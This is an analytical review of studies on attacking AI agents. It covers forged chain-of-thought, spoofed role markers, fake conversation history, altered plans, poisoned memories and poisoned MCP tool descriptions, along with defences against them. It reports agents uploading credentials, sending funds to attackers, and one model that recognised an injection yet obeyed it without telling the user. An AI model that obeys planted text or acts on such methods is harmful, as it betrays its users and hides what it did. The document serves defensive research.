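A model that reasons before it answers has learned to act on the conclusions of that reasoning. It has little cause to check them as it would check claims from someone else. If an attacker can get the model to accept text as its own reasoning, the attacker doesn't need to persuade it, because the decision appears to have been made already.

Ye and colleagues built an attack based on this idea and called it CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", a common name for written-out reasoning. A second language model writes a paragraph that imitates the target's reasoning style and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker adds this paragraph to the request and sends it once. Ye and colleagues first tested the attack in ordinary chat, using 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded in 0–4% of cases.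 With forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models and above 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. On three models from other companies, it ranged from 74% to 92%.

In the test more relevant to tool-using models, an agent had to summarize a Wikipedia page. The agent could run commands on a computer that held a file of credentials, and the page contained a hidden instruction to upload that file. Ye and colleagues tested the same 100 pages with the instruction alone and with a paragraph of forged reasoning added. They counted any attempt to upload the file as a successful attack, even if the upload failed. The instruction alone succeeded in 26% of cases on gpt-oss-20b and in 0–2% on the other models. With the forged reasoning, the attack succeeded in 56–70% of cases on every model.

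In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. After reading the page, which included forged reasoning, the agent at first noted that it wasn't allowed to upload secrets. It then followed the forged reasoning and uploaded the file. The probe readings for these attacks fit the explanation. On average, the forged reasoning had a reasoning score of 84% and a tool score of 11%, although all of it was tool output. The planted command had a user score of 51%.

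The added paragraph contains both an argument and a style, and two tests by Ye and colleagues in the chat setting suggest that its success depends mostly on the style. In the first, they replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt or owned a lucky coin. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. In the second, they had a language model rewrite the forgeries in plain prose, keeping the argument but removing the style. Success fell from 61% to 10%.

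They then removed one feature of the style at a time on gpt-oss-20b:

| What the rewrite changed | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Everything | 20% | 10% |

The 61% in the top row is lower than the rate of over 80% the paper gives for this model elsewhere, so the differences between rows are more useful than the levels. Sentence structure mattered most, but changing a single phrase still lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points. None of these edits would have affected a model that identified its own reasoning by the markers.

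### Whether the confusion causes the failure

In the chat attacks, the success rate rose with the reasoning score of the forged text, from 9% among the lowest-scoring attempts to 90% among the highest. This adds little independent evidence, because half of the 626 attempts used the rewritten versions, which had low scores and low success for reasons the style test had already shown.

The test on agents is better designed. Ye and colleagues put the same upload command inside 212 different frames. Some frames stated explicitly that the text came from the user or from a tool, some copied the chat templates of other models, and some gave no information about the source. The researchers measured the user score of the command's tokens, excluding the frame, and ran 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the user score was lowest and 70% where it was highest.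 Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score.

One might suspect that these frames are just better attacks, for some reason unrelated to the model's judgment of the speaker. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a model that takes the declared source into account:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + 0.84 (if the frame declares "user") − 0.64 (if it declares "tool").

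Even when two frames declare the same source, the one with a user score 10 points higher has about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601).

Ye and colleagues' evidence is weakest for their claim that role confusion is a causal driver of success. When they changed the text, both the user score and the success rate changed. The confusion may have produced the success, or the change in text may have affected the two separately. They didn't test this by keeping the text fixed, shifting the activations in the direction the probe associates with "user", and checking whether the agent became more obedient. Zhan and colleagues did intervene inside models by swapping the vectors at forged markers, but they measured only whether the attack worked and didn't use a role probe.

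Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations may barely change the model's behavior, even if the probe predicts that behavior well. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models a system message and a user message with incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy before it had written a word. Guessing would have given 50%, and a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased reached 80%. The researchers then added various probes' directions to the activations while the model wrote, to try to make it follow the system message more often. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only from 13.2% to 15.6%. An average of four directions,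 each from a probe trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

An accurate probe can therefore detect something that has little influence on what the model does. Balp-Straffon and colleagues were predicting who would win, rather than how the model identifies the speaker, so their result doesn't refute the role probes. But it shows that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that what it detects causes the model's behavior.

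### Content cues and structure cues

The agent test also provides evidence that style alone doesn't determine who a model thinks is speaking. The command's wording and style were the same every time, but its user score depended on the frame around it. Ye and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, extending their claim from style to any cue an attacker can control.

Edelman and colleagues divide these cues into two kinds. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message. For example, a short instruction probably comes from the user, and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Structure cues are the role name and the markers that open and close the message. The reliable way to identify the speaker also uses structure, but it counts only real reserved tokens.

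To show how a model could get this wrong, they constructed a small two-layer network by hand that can follow any of three rules. To judge by content, the network gives each token x the score

ℓ(x) = log [P(x in user text) / P(x in tool text)],

which is positive when users are more likely than tools to produce that token. If the average over the recent tokens is positive, the network decides that the user is speaking. To judge by structure, it finds the latest role name that follows the opening of a message. A setting η determines how much a forged opening counts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (as good as a real one). The table shows how each rule copes with text planted in tool output:

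| Rule | No attack | User-like text, no forged markers | Forged markers, tool-like text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Structure, any marker (η = 1) | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Structure, reserved tokens only (η = 0) | correct | correct | correct | correct |

In a conversation without forged markers, η has no effect on what the network computes, so training on any number of such conversations can't teach the network to ignore forgeries. The network is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that large models contain anything like it. But it explains how a model could attribute every message correctly in ordinary use and still treat the first forged marker it receives as real.

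Edelman and colleagues then tested which cues real models use. In their "Who Said What" test, they give the model a finished conversation and ask at the end whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. They compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the true answer.

The test has two versions. To mislead by content, researchers paste several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into a single message without any markers, then ask the model who is speaking in a snippet from the middle. A model that relies on content will name the original speaker. To mislead by structure, they fill every message with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and put forged markers inside one of the messages.

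The models differed widely. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but forged markers did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by forged markers, and Qwen3.5-27B was fooled by both every time. This test suggests that a theory based on style alone describes some models reasonably well and others badly. Ye and colleagues ran their role probes on four open-weight models. If those four happened to respond in the same way, the probes would not have revealed a case like Gemini 3.6 Flash.

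The test is an imperfect measure of how much each cue influences a model. Edelman and colleagues tried many styles of forged marker on each model and kept the most effective, which makes structure look stronger than it would have with a single style. The results also depended on the wording of the question, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the apparent pattern that models resistant to one kind of cue are weak against the other. A model's answers about who is speaking might also differ from its behavior, but in the two open models where the researchers checked this, a model named the wrong source for a planted passage if and only if the passage had fooled it.

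### Role spoofing against closed models

An attacker can combine the cues. Edelman and colleagues paired forged markers with text that sounds like the right speaker and tested this on six closed models in AgentDojo's office environment. They split all special tokens, so the planted text never contained a real reserved token.

Many of AgentDojo's attacker goals are openly suspicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and deleting the original email. A model may refuse such a request even from its own user, and that refusal says nothing about whether it identified the speaker. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often each model carried out the same kind of task when the user really asked for it, and divided:

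ratio = success rate when planted in tool output / success rate when the user asks.

| Model | Planted in tool output | User really asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

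The normalization changes the ranking. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer planted tasks than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also refused or failed most of these tasks when its user asked for them. It made no measurable distinction between the user and the forgery (its ratio exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error). Sonnet 5 was better at telling the two apart. The raw rate still matters more to someone whose files might be stolen. The ratio is a better guide to role confusion, although it compares two averages and isn't the share of cases in which the model was fooled.

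Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler set of 24 tasks, in which the attacker's request comes from the same pool as the user's. Many of these requests are harmless, so a model has less reason to refuse them. The attack succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the three Claude models. The rate was lower on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, but the AgentDojo results don't suggest that this model resists attacks in general.

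These rates assume that the planted text reaches the tool output exactly as written, which is generous to the attacker. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to a standard data format first. This replaces characters such as line breaks with codes and disrupts forged messages that rely on them, so the results aren't comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test under stricter conditions on two models. With AgentDojo's usual format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack didn't succeed against Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Opus 5's protection evidently came from the details of AgentDojo's format, and developers who use JSON wouldn't have it.

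### Obeying text from a known source

The evidence so far suggests that models often mistake who is speaking and that this helps attackers a great deal. Ye and colleagues go further and attribute prompt injection in general to role confusion. If that were right, two instructions placed openly in the same tool result should be about equally likely to succeed, unless one sounds more like a trusted speaker.

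A study self-published by Dave Fisher on LessWrong, a discussion forum, found that models were much more likely to follow a planted instruction to add something to their answer than one to replace it. Fisher made just over 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In most of them, the user asked about the weather, and the tool's result contained a planted instruction to output a meaningless code word. When the instruction was to include the code word in the reply, the model complied in 85 of 96 attempts (88.5%). When the instruction was to give the code word instead of an answer, in equally calm language, the model complied in 33 of 96 (34.4%). An aggressive version of the second instruction had a similar result, with 37 of 96.

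Fisher concludes that models follow a planted instruction when they can do it alongside the user's task, and resist when they would have to drop the task. Most real attacks are compatible with the user's task. For example, an attacker who wants the March report has no reason to stop the assistant from also sending it to the accountant.

The comparison is confounded, however, because the line requesting an addition was presented as a system note and the calm line requesting a replacement wasn't. Ye and colleagues had found that such declarations shift the role a model assigns to text, so some of the 54-point gap may be due to role confusion. The same problem affects Fisher's test with money, in which a customer-support model can issue refunds and a line planted in a customer's ticket instructs it to pay out $500. A polite aside produced a refund in 1 of 48 attempts, a calm system note in 24,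 and a line declaring an override of the refund policy in 9. The system note may have produced more refunds than the aside because it appeared to come from a higher-ranked source. That can't explain why the declared override produced so many fewer than the note, since an override sounds at least as authoritative. Fisher's explanation is that the models detected the stated breach of policy.

The written reasoning of the largest Qwen3.5 model is the best evidence that a model can recognize where an instruction came from and still obey it. Over 86 attempts, the model identified the planted line as a prompt injection 62 times and complied 39 times, so it did both at least 15 times (62 + 39 − 86). It never told the user. In its reasoning, it guessed that the person grading the test wanted it to obey. A code word with no purpose makes the test easy to recognize, and the model might behave differently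 when real money or files are involved. Still, better role perception would not have helped in the attempts where it identified the injection and complied anyway. MiniMax-M3, by contrast, noticed the injection in 81 of 87 attempts and complied in 5.

For other models, Fisher's results support the role confusion account. Claude Opus 5 followed a plain instruction in none of six attempts when it appeared in a tool result, and in all six when it came from the user. When Fisher put forged markers around the instruction in the tool result, Opus 5 complied in 33% of attempts if the markers used a generic format and in 83% if they were copied from another company's chat template. The instruction didn't change, so its style can't explain the difference.

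Fisher's study deserves less weight than the others. Nobody has reviewed it, it used only six attempts per model in each condition, and Fisher found four errors in the scoring and design during the work, each of which had changed an important figure. The large differences are probably real, but the rates for single models could easily be off by tens of points.

### Position, role and label

Ye and colleagues found that the position of text also affects the role a model assigns to it. They removed all markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens in. On gpt-oss-20b, the system message had a system score of about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning had a score close to 100%. They then used the ratio of system score to user score to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 conflicts between a system and a user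 instruction. The ratio predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is better than the other predictors they tried, but it leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

In most tests of the instruction hierarchy, the system message normally comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so the tests can't separate the effects of these three features. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied them separately. It used harmless conflicts, such as five sources each asking for a different naming style in a data file, so its results concern obedience in general, not attacks. It tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with reasoning on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million scored replies.

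Position had a large effect, but its direction varied with the message layout and the model. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of replies. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23–63%. The Qwen models usually followed the later message. They also usually followed a later line over a policy at the start of the system message, whereas gpt-oss followed the policy in 63% of replies on the smaller model and 76% on the larger. These percentages count only replies that followed one of the two lines.

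This complicates some of the results on system messages. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions. To measure the value of the system role, they took how often a model follows an instruction in the system message and subtracted how often it follows the same instruction when both are in one user message. The difference was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the system role makes the Llama model less likely to follow an instruction. But putting the two instructions in separate messages also removes the advantage of coming first in a shared one. In the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, the first line lost between 20 and 61 points from that change alone. None of those was a Llama model, so it is unclear how much of the −0.29 is due to the role.

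Laddha and colleagues compared the effects of the role and a written label more directly. They put a policy at the start of the conversation, either in the real system message or in a user message, below a line that labeled it as the operator's policy. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This may be partly because chat templates put tool descriptions in the system message, so the two versions also differed in where the policy appeared relative to those descriptions. The disadvantage disappeared in tasks without tools.

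The gpt-oss models gave a different result when the policy came last. They followed it in about 88% of conflicts when it was in the real developer message, which ranks above the user's on these models, and in 54–63% when the same words were in a user message with a label. The role marker therefore had a substantial effect late in a conversation, where the probe of Ye and colleagues had found almost no trace of the system role on gpt-oss-20b. These findings don't flatly contradict each other, because the experiments used different messages and the developer role isn't quite the system role. But a model that retained no information about the marker couldn't have treated the two versions so differently. Either the probe missed something the model uses, or the marker influences the model in some way other than through the role the model assigns to the text.

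When a model follows either of two conflicting instructions, its reply seldom mentions the other. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between two sources and found that, in every configuration, at most 2.92% of the replies that took a side mentioned a conflict or hedged.

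## False histories, stored memories and tool descriptions

An attacker doesn't always need to imitate a trusted speaker, because some of the text a model already trusts was written by a stranger or could have been changed by one. The email assistant treats its earlier messages as a record of what happened, its saved memories as facts about the user, and its tool descriptions as part of its setup. The application wraps all of this text in genuine role markers, so repairing the tokenizer doesn't protect against a false entry.

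### Invented conversation history

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, the application sends all the earlier messages again with the new one. Many services leave the message history with the client, the program on the user's side, and accept whatever list of messages it sends. The client can therefore insert an assistant message that the model never wrote.

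In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) used an invented assistant message to get models to produce forbidden content. In the message, the assistant discusses a sensitive subject and offers to give restricted details if the user wants them. The attacker then answers yes. In the conversation history, the assistant has already decided to help, so the model only has to continue.

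The paper tested 11 harmful tasks on models from several companies, and only the two Llama-2 models resisted every task. It ran each task five times and counted it as a success if any run worked. This rule favors the attacker, because an attack with a 20% chance of working on each run would pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But most tasks succeeded on the first run. A more serious limitation is that the paper has no results for the same requests without the invented history, so we can't tell how much the history added. The models all date from early 2025 or before.

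*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared the same setup presented as a conversation with alternating turns and as one long user message. The single message worked far better than a direct request, and the conversation worked better still on every model. Much of the effect therefore comes from the content, but presenting that content as earlier turns increases the effect.

In these two studies the attacker is the user, but a user of the email assistant faces a greater risk from someone else editing the record. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, list several ways this could happen, including unprotected storage on the user's device, a compromised browser extension, and a cloud service that stores the application's conversations. They cite a database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat records to the public. That case shows that such stores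 can be badly protected, but not that anyone has altered one to mislead a model.

Russinovich and Salem propose two fixes but tested neither. In one, the service stores the history itself and accepts only the new message from the client. The client can then no longer edit the history, but the service has to pay to store every user's conversations.

The other repair is a digital signature. After each reply, the service computes a code from the conversation and a secret key, and sends the code to the client. The client returns the code with the next request, and the service recomputes it from the messages it receives. If anyone has changed a word, the two codes differ, and nobody can produce a valid code without the key. The signature must cover the whole conversation, in order, or an attacker could move a genuine reply into a different conversation.

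Both repairs protect the record from later changes, but they don't ensure that its contents are true. If the history includes an email with a false address for the accountant, the signature only confirms that the mail tool returned that email. The repairs also assume that the attacker doesn't control the service, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls both the server and the client. Russinovich and Salem suggest that such a model would itself have to reject unsigned history, which would mean changing the model.

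### Altered plans

Agents that work through long tasks also store a plan or a log of their progress and reread it before each step. Patlan and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can change only this stored text, not the user's request, the web pages or the system message. They used two web-browsing agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Browser-use chooses each step from the user's goal and its log. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks, sends them one at a time to a second component, and compares progress with the plan after every step.

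In each of 45 tasks, the user made an ordinary request and the attacker tried to get the agent to send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. Without defences, planted web text and altered plans both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then put delimiters around web content and added safety rules to the system message. On Agent-E, these defences stopped most attacks through web pages, but a single change to the first plan still succeeded in 46% of cases. The equivalent attack on Browser-use's stored record succeeded in 63%.

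Those rates depended on how well the planted steps fitted the task. On Browser-use, an instruction to send the data worked 19% of the time when it was unrelated to the task and 31% when it was on the same topic. The 63% came from a chain in which each step seemed to follow from the last. If the user wanted a recipe, for example, the steps might be to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and send that address to ATTACKER SITE. In a separate test on Agent-E, planted steps related to the task changed the agent's stated opinion in 94.7% of attempts but got it to give a wrong factual answer in only 18.7%. A planner can check a claim about a population against facts it has learned, but it has no similar way to check a claim about which racing circuit is best.

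The attacker in the data-theft test was unusually well informed, because a language model wrote each injection after reading what the agent had done so far. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents treat a corrupted plan than of how often an outsider could corrupt one.

### From an email to a saved memory

An attacker who can't access the stored record directly may still get the assistant to write to it. Suppose the email assistant can save notes for later sessions. In March it reads an email saying that the accountant's address has changed to ATTACKER ADDRESS, and it saves the new address as a fact about the user's contacts. In a new session in April, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant the latest report. The original email is no longer in the context, and the application gives the model the note without the tool marker that preceded the claim in March or any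 other sign that it came from a stranger's email. The address therefore looks like something the assistant already knows.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text gets into an agent's memory. An agent may save something because the text tells it to, or because its system message asks it to keep useful information. It may also store a summary of a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a procedure for later use. Summaries are easy to exploit because a model tends to keep repeated information, so an attacker can make a false claim seem important by stating it several times.

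Dash and colleagues tested planted text on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running gpt-oss-120b. After each task, they checked whether the agent had stored the attacker's instruction or an equivalent. If it had, they opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the stored entry affected the response. The "later effect" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the entry.

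| Planted text | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, later effect | HERMES, stored | HERMES, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
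| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The attack succeeds only if both steps work. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves to memory more readily, and it copies its stored memory into the system message at the start of every session, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can come back with the highest role in the conversation. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

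These rates may not hold for other agents. Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and in the email, Slack and web tasks they gave the agent the planted text in a block labeled as untrusted instead of having it fetch the text with a tool.

### Memory shared between users

In some systems, one person's messages can enter the memory that the agent uses for everybody. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept one history across all users and platforms. An attacker on Discord, a chat service, sent a message that contained invented history in ElizaOS's format and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered and stored the whole message. Later, when a different user on X asked the agent to transfer cryptocurrency, it retrieved the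 invented history and sent the funds to the attacker's address. The researchers ran the transfer on a test network, so nobody lost money.

They also compared false memories with ordinary injections in tool output on four models from 2024 and early 2025. Both attacks used the same core instructions, but the injections were surrounded by persuasive wording, while the memories were introduced with a neutral phrase. Ordinary injections almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the test. Part of this difference may come from the test software putting memories next to the user's request, where a model could easily have taken them for something the user wrote.

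*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA. The attack targets an agent that stores each request with the reasoning it led to, and shows the model the most similar cases when a new request comes in. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. In the medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent uses the remark in its reasoning and stores the case. The attacker then repeats the request with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. The earlier cases lead the agent to the same conclusion each time, until it stores a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B's records. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent finds this case and follows its reasoning to B's records.

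The agent stored the attacker's reasoning in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led to the attacker's target. These averages cover agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from before 2025. The conditions favored the attacker because the memory started empty or with four honest records. On one of two medical datasets, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of honest requests rose from 25 to 100. On the other dataset and in online shopping, it stayed above 80%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly objects that MINJA's tests used largely idealized settings.

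MINJA also needs a memory that users share. Giving each user a separate memory prevents the attack unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. Separate memories wouldn't have protected the email assistant, because the user's own assistant read and saved the false address.

### Companies that plant memories

Ordinary businesses have already tried to write to the memory of people's AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, whose links open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind among the links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in fields that included health, finance and legal services, all of them real businesses rather than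 criminals. Free tools make such a button easy to add to a website.

The instruction hierarchy helps little here because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, even though the user may never have read it. Asking an assistant to remember something is also a normal request.

Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported earlier. The finding shows that companies have a motive and an easy method, but not how many assistants now hold such entries. Microsoft recommends that users check where a link leads before clicking, review the assistant's saved memories, delete unfamiliar ones, and clear the memory after following a suspicious link.

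### Checks on memory

Software that inspects entries before storing them can miss false statements, which may contain nothing suspicious. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company builds. The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong number of music playlists. The false entries made up 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The screening software, which had caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in another test, accepted all 360 false entries. It would have needed the right answers to reject them. The test assumed that the attacker knew roughly what the user would ask, which is less realistic for personal trivia than for something like an accountant's address.

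A record of where each entry came from doesn't require anyone to judge whether it is true. The application knows whether text came from the user, a tool or another agent, and can attach that information when it saves the entry. Aegis uses the source to rank memories:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source + other terms.

If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one when

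lead in similarity > b × (difference in trust) / a.

With Aegis's default settings, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false entries gained 0.32 in similarity just from being worded like the questions, which was enough to outrank trusted entries, so the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then increased b until an untrusted entry lost 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45. An untrusted entry then needed a similarity lead of about 0.54, which few entries of any kind can reach.

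This worked as long as the useful information came from trusted sources. In a memory where most untrusted entries were harmless, the higher setting raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70%. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system didn't retrieve them for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. The email assistant would often have this problem, because a real change of address also arrives by email. Karunanidhi suggests reserving some places in the retrieved results for trusted entries instead of lowering the scores of untrusted ones, but hasn't built this.

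The agent also has to keep the record of a text's source when it rewrites the text. Karunanidhi discusses Louck's argument that an attacker can hide the source of a claim by getting the agent to summarize it, so that the agent appears to be the author. MINJA's records have the same problem, since the agent did write the reasoning in them. A summary of a stranger's email should therefore keep the label that marks the email as coming from a stranger.

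Requiring approval for writes lets the user decide before the agent saves anything. If the assistant is about to store a new address for the user's accountant because of an email, the user can call the accountant to check. But approval is only useful if users know what they are approving. Among the attacks on OpenClaw, the most successful at getting an entry stored was the one that waited for the user to agree to something in the conversation. It would be safer for the application, rather than the model, to show the exact entry and its source and ask about that alone. Frequent questions would also teach people to click yes, so it makes sense to ask only about entries that could affect payments, recipients or security settings. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, which would also reduce the number of questions.

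Expiry deletes entries after a set time or gives them less weight as they age. This limits how long a forgotten entry can do harm, but it also loses useful ones. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry doesn't stop an attacker who can write to memory shortly before the victim uses it. They didn't measure the effect of expiry. Neither Karunanidhi nor Dash and colleagues tested user approval.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports results for another defence, memory sanitization. Without defences, poisoned entries moved the answers of ten agents toward the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. Sanitization reduced the overall rate to 27%, but it was much less effective on harder cases, with a rate of 8% at the easiest of three difficulty levels and 37% at the hardest.

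### Poisoned tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting an assistant's application to outside programs, called servers, that offer tools. When the application connects, each server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the application puts them into the model's context, often in the system message.

Whoever runs a server can therefore write text that the model reads alongside its developer's rules. Suppose the user of the email assistant adds a weather tool from an unknown company. The tool's description explains how to get a forecast, then says that all outgoing mail must go to an address the attacker controls, and gives a reason. When the user asks the assistant to send a report to the accountant, the model calls the genuine mail tool, which the user has approved for this purpose, but enters the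 attacker's address. Because the model never calls the weather tool, a permission system that checks only which tools are called would detect nothing unusual.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested this kind of attack with tool descriptions from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to each server's list, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tool it called and with what arguments. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 models and settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the figures describe models in use in 2024 and 2025.

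Changing the details of an action the user had requested worked best, succeeding in 46.7% of cases on average. When the description of an everyday tool, such as a clock, included an instruction to do something harmful before using it, the attack worked in 36.7% of cases. Descriptions written as a background rule that called for an additional action succeeded in 26.7%. Wang and colleagues think changed details are harder for a model to detect because it still calls the tool that the user's request requires.

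The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues don't count that as a success because the attack is no longer hidden, even though the description changed what the model did.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned before acting, the attack success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. On the largest Qwen3 model, it rose from 17.2% to 50.6%. Zhan and colleagues had also found that reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept forged markers. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. However, the evidence on size is mixed, since Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8B both with and without reasoning.

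Instructions that work when planted in tool output may fail in a tool description. When the researchers moved InjecAgent's planted instructions into tool descriptions, their success rate on Qwen3-8B dropped to 0.1%, even with reasoning. Tool output is usually the last thing the model reads before it acts, whereas it reads a description among many others before the request arrives, so a planted description has to state when its rule applies. A low attack success rate on InjecAgent or AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a poisoned description.

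### Reviewing and pinning descriptions

A person or a program can review tool descriptions before the model sees them. Wang and colleagues suggest removing text that sounds like a command, but good descriptions also contain commands, such as a note that dates must have a certain format. Rules for somebody else's tool are a stronger sign of manipulation, since a weather tool has no obvious reason to mention email recipients. Some tools do depend on each other, so a reviewer would still have to judge each case. MCPTox doesn't test any form of review.

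A tool's description can also change after the user approves it, and the user may not notice. The server sends its descriptions whenever the application connects, so its owner can supply a harmless one until the user has approved the tool and then replace it. The tool keeps its name, so an application that records only the names of approved tools will pass the new description to the model.

Pinning prevents a tool's description from changing unnoticed after the user approves it. At approval, the application computes and stores a short fingerprint of the full description, including the parts that explain each input. It computes the fingerprint again at every later connection, and if the two differ, it withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The comparison is exact and doesn't rely on a model's judgment, so clever wording can't hide a change. But pinning doesn't help if the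 description was already poisoned when the user approved it. It also doesn't cover the tool's output or the server's code, both of which can change while the description stays the same.

*MCPSecBench* (2025) separates protections that work before an MCP server runs, such as review and pinning, from those that work while the assistant is using it. For protection during use, Wang and colleagues propose comparing each tool call with the user's request before carrying it out. In the email example, that check could detect that ATTACKER ADDRESS isn't the accountant's only if it had a reliable record of the real address.

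### Messages from other agents

When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent usually gets only the first agent's message, not the material it was based on. If the first agent has read an email with a false address planted in it, its report may include the address without mentioning the email. Even if the receiving agent correctly attributes the message to the first agent, nothing in the message shows that the address came from a stranger.

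The clearest measurements of this come from memory. *MemPoison* compared memory entries from other agents, tools and users, and found that entries from agents and tools consistently corrupted more answers than entries from users. Under the instruction hierarchy, one would expect the opposite. Models may fail to apply the hierarchy to stored text, or entries may reach them without the information needed to apply it.

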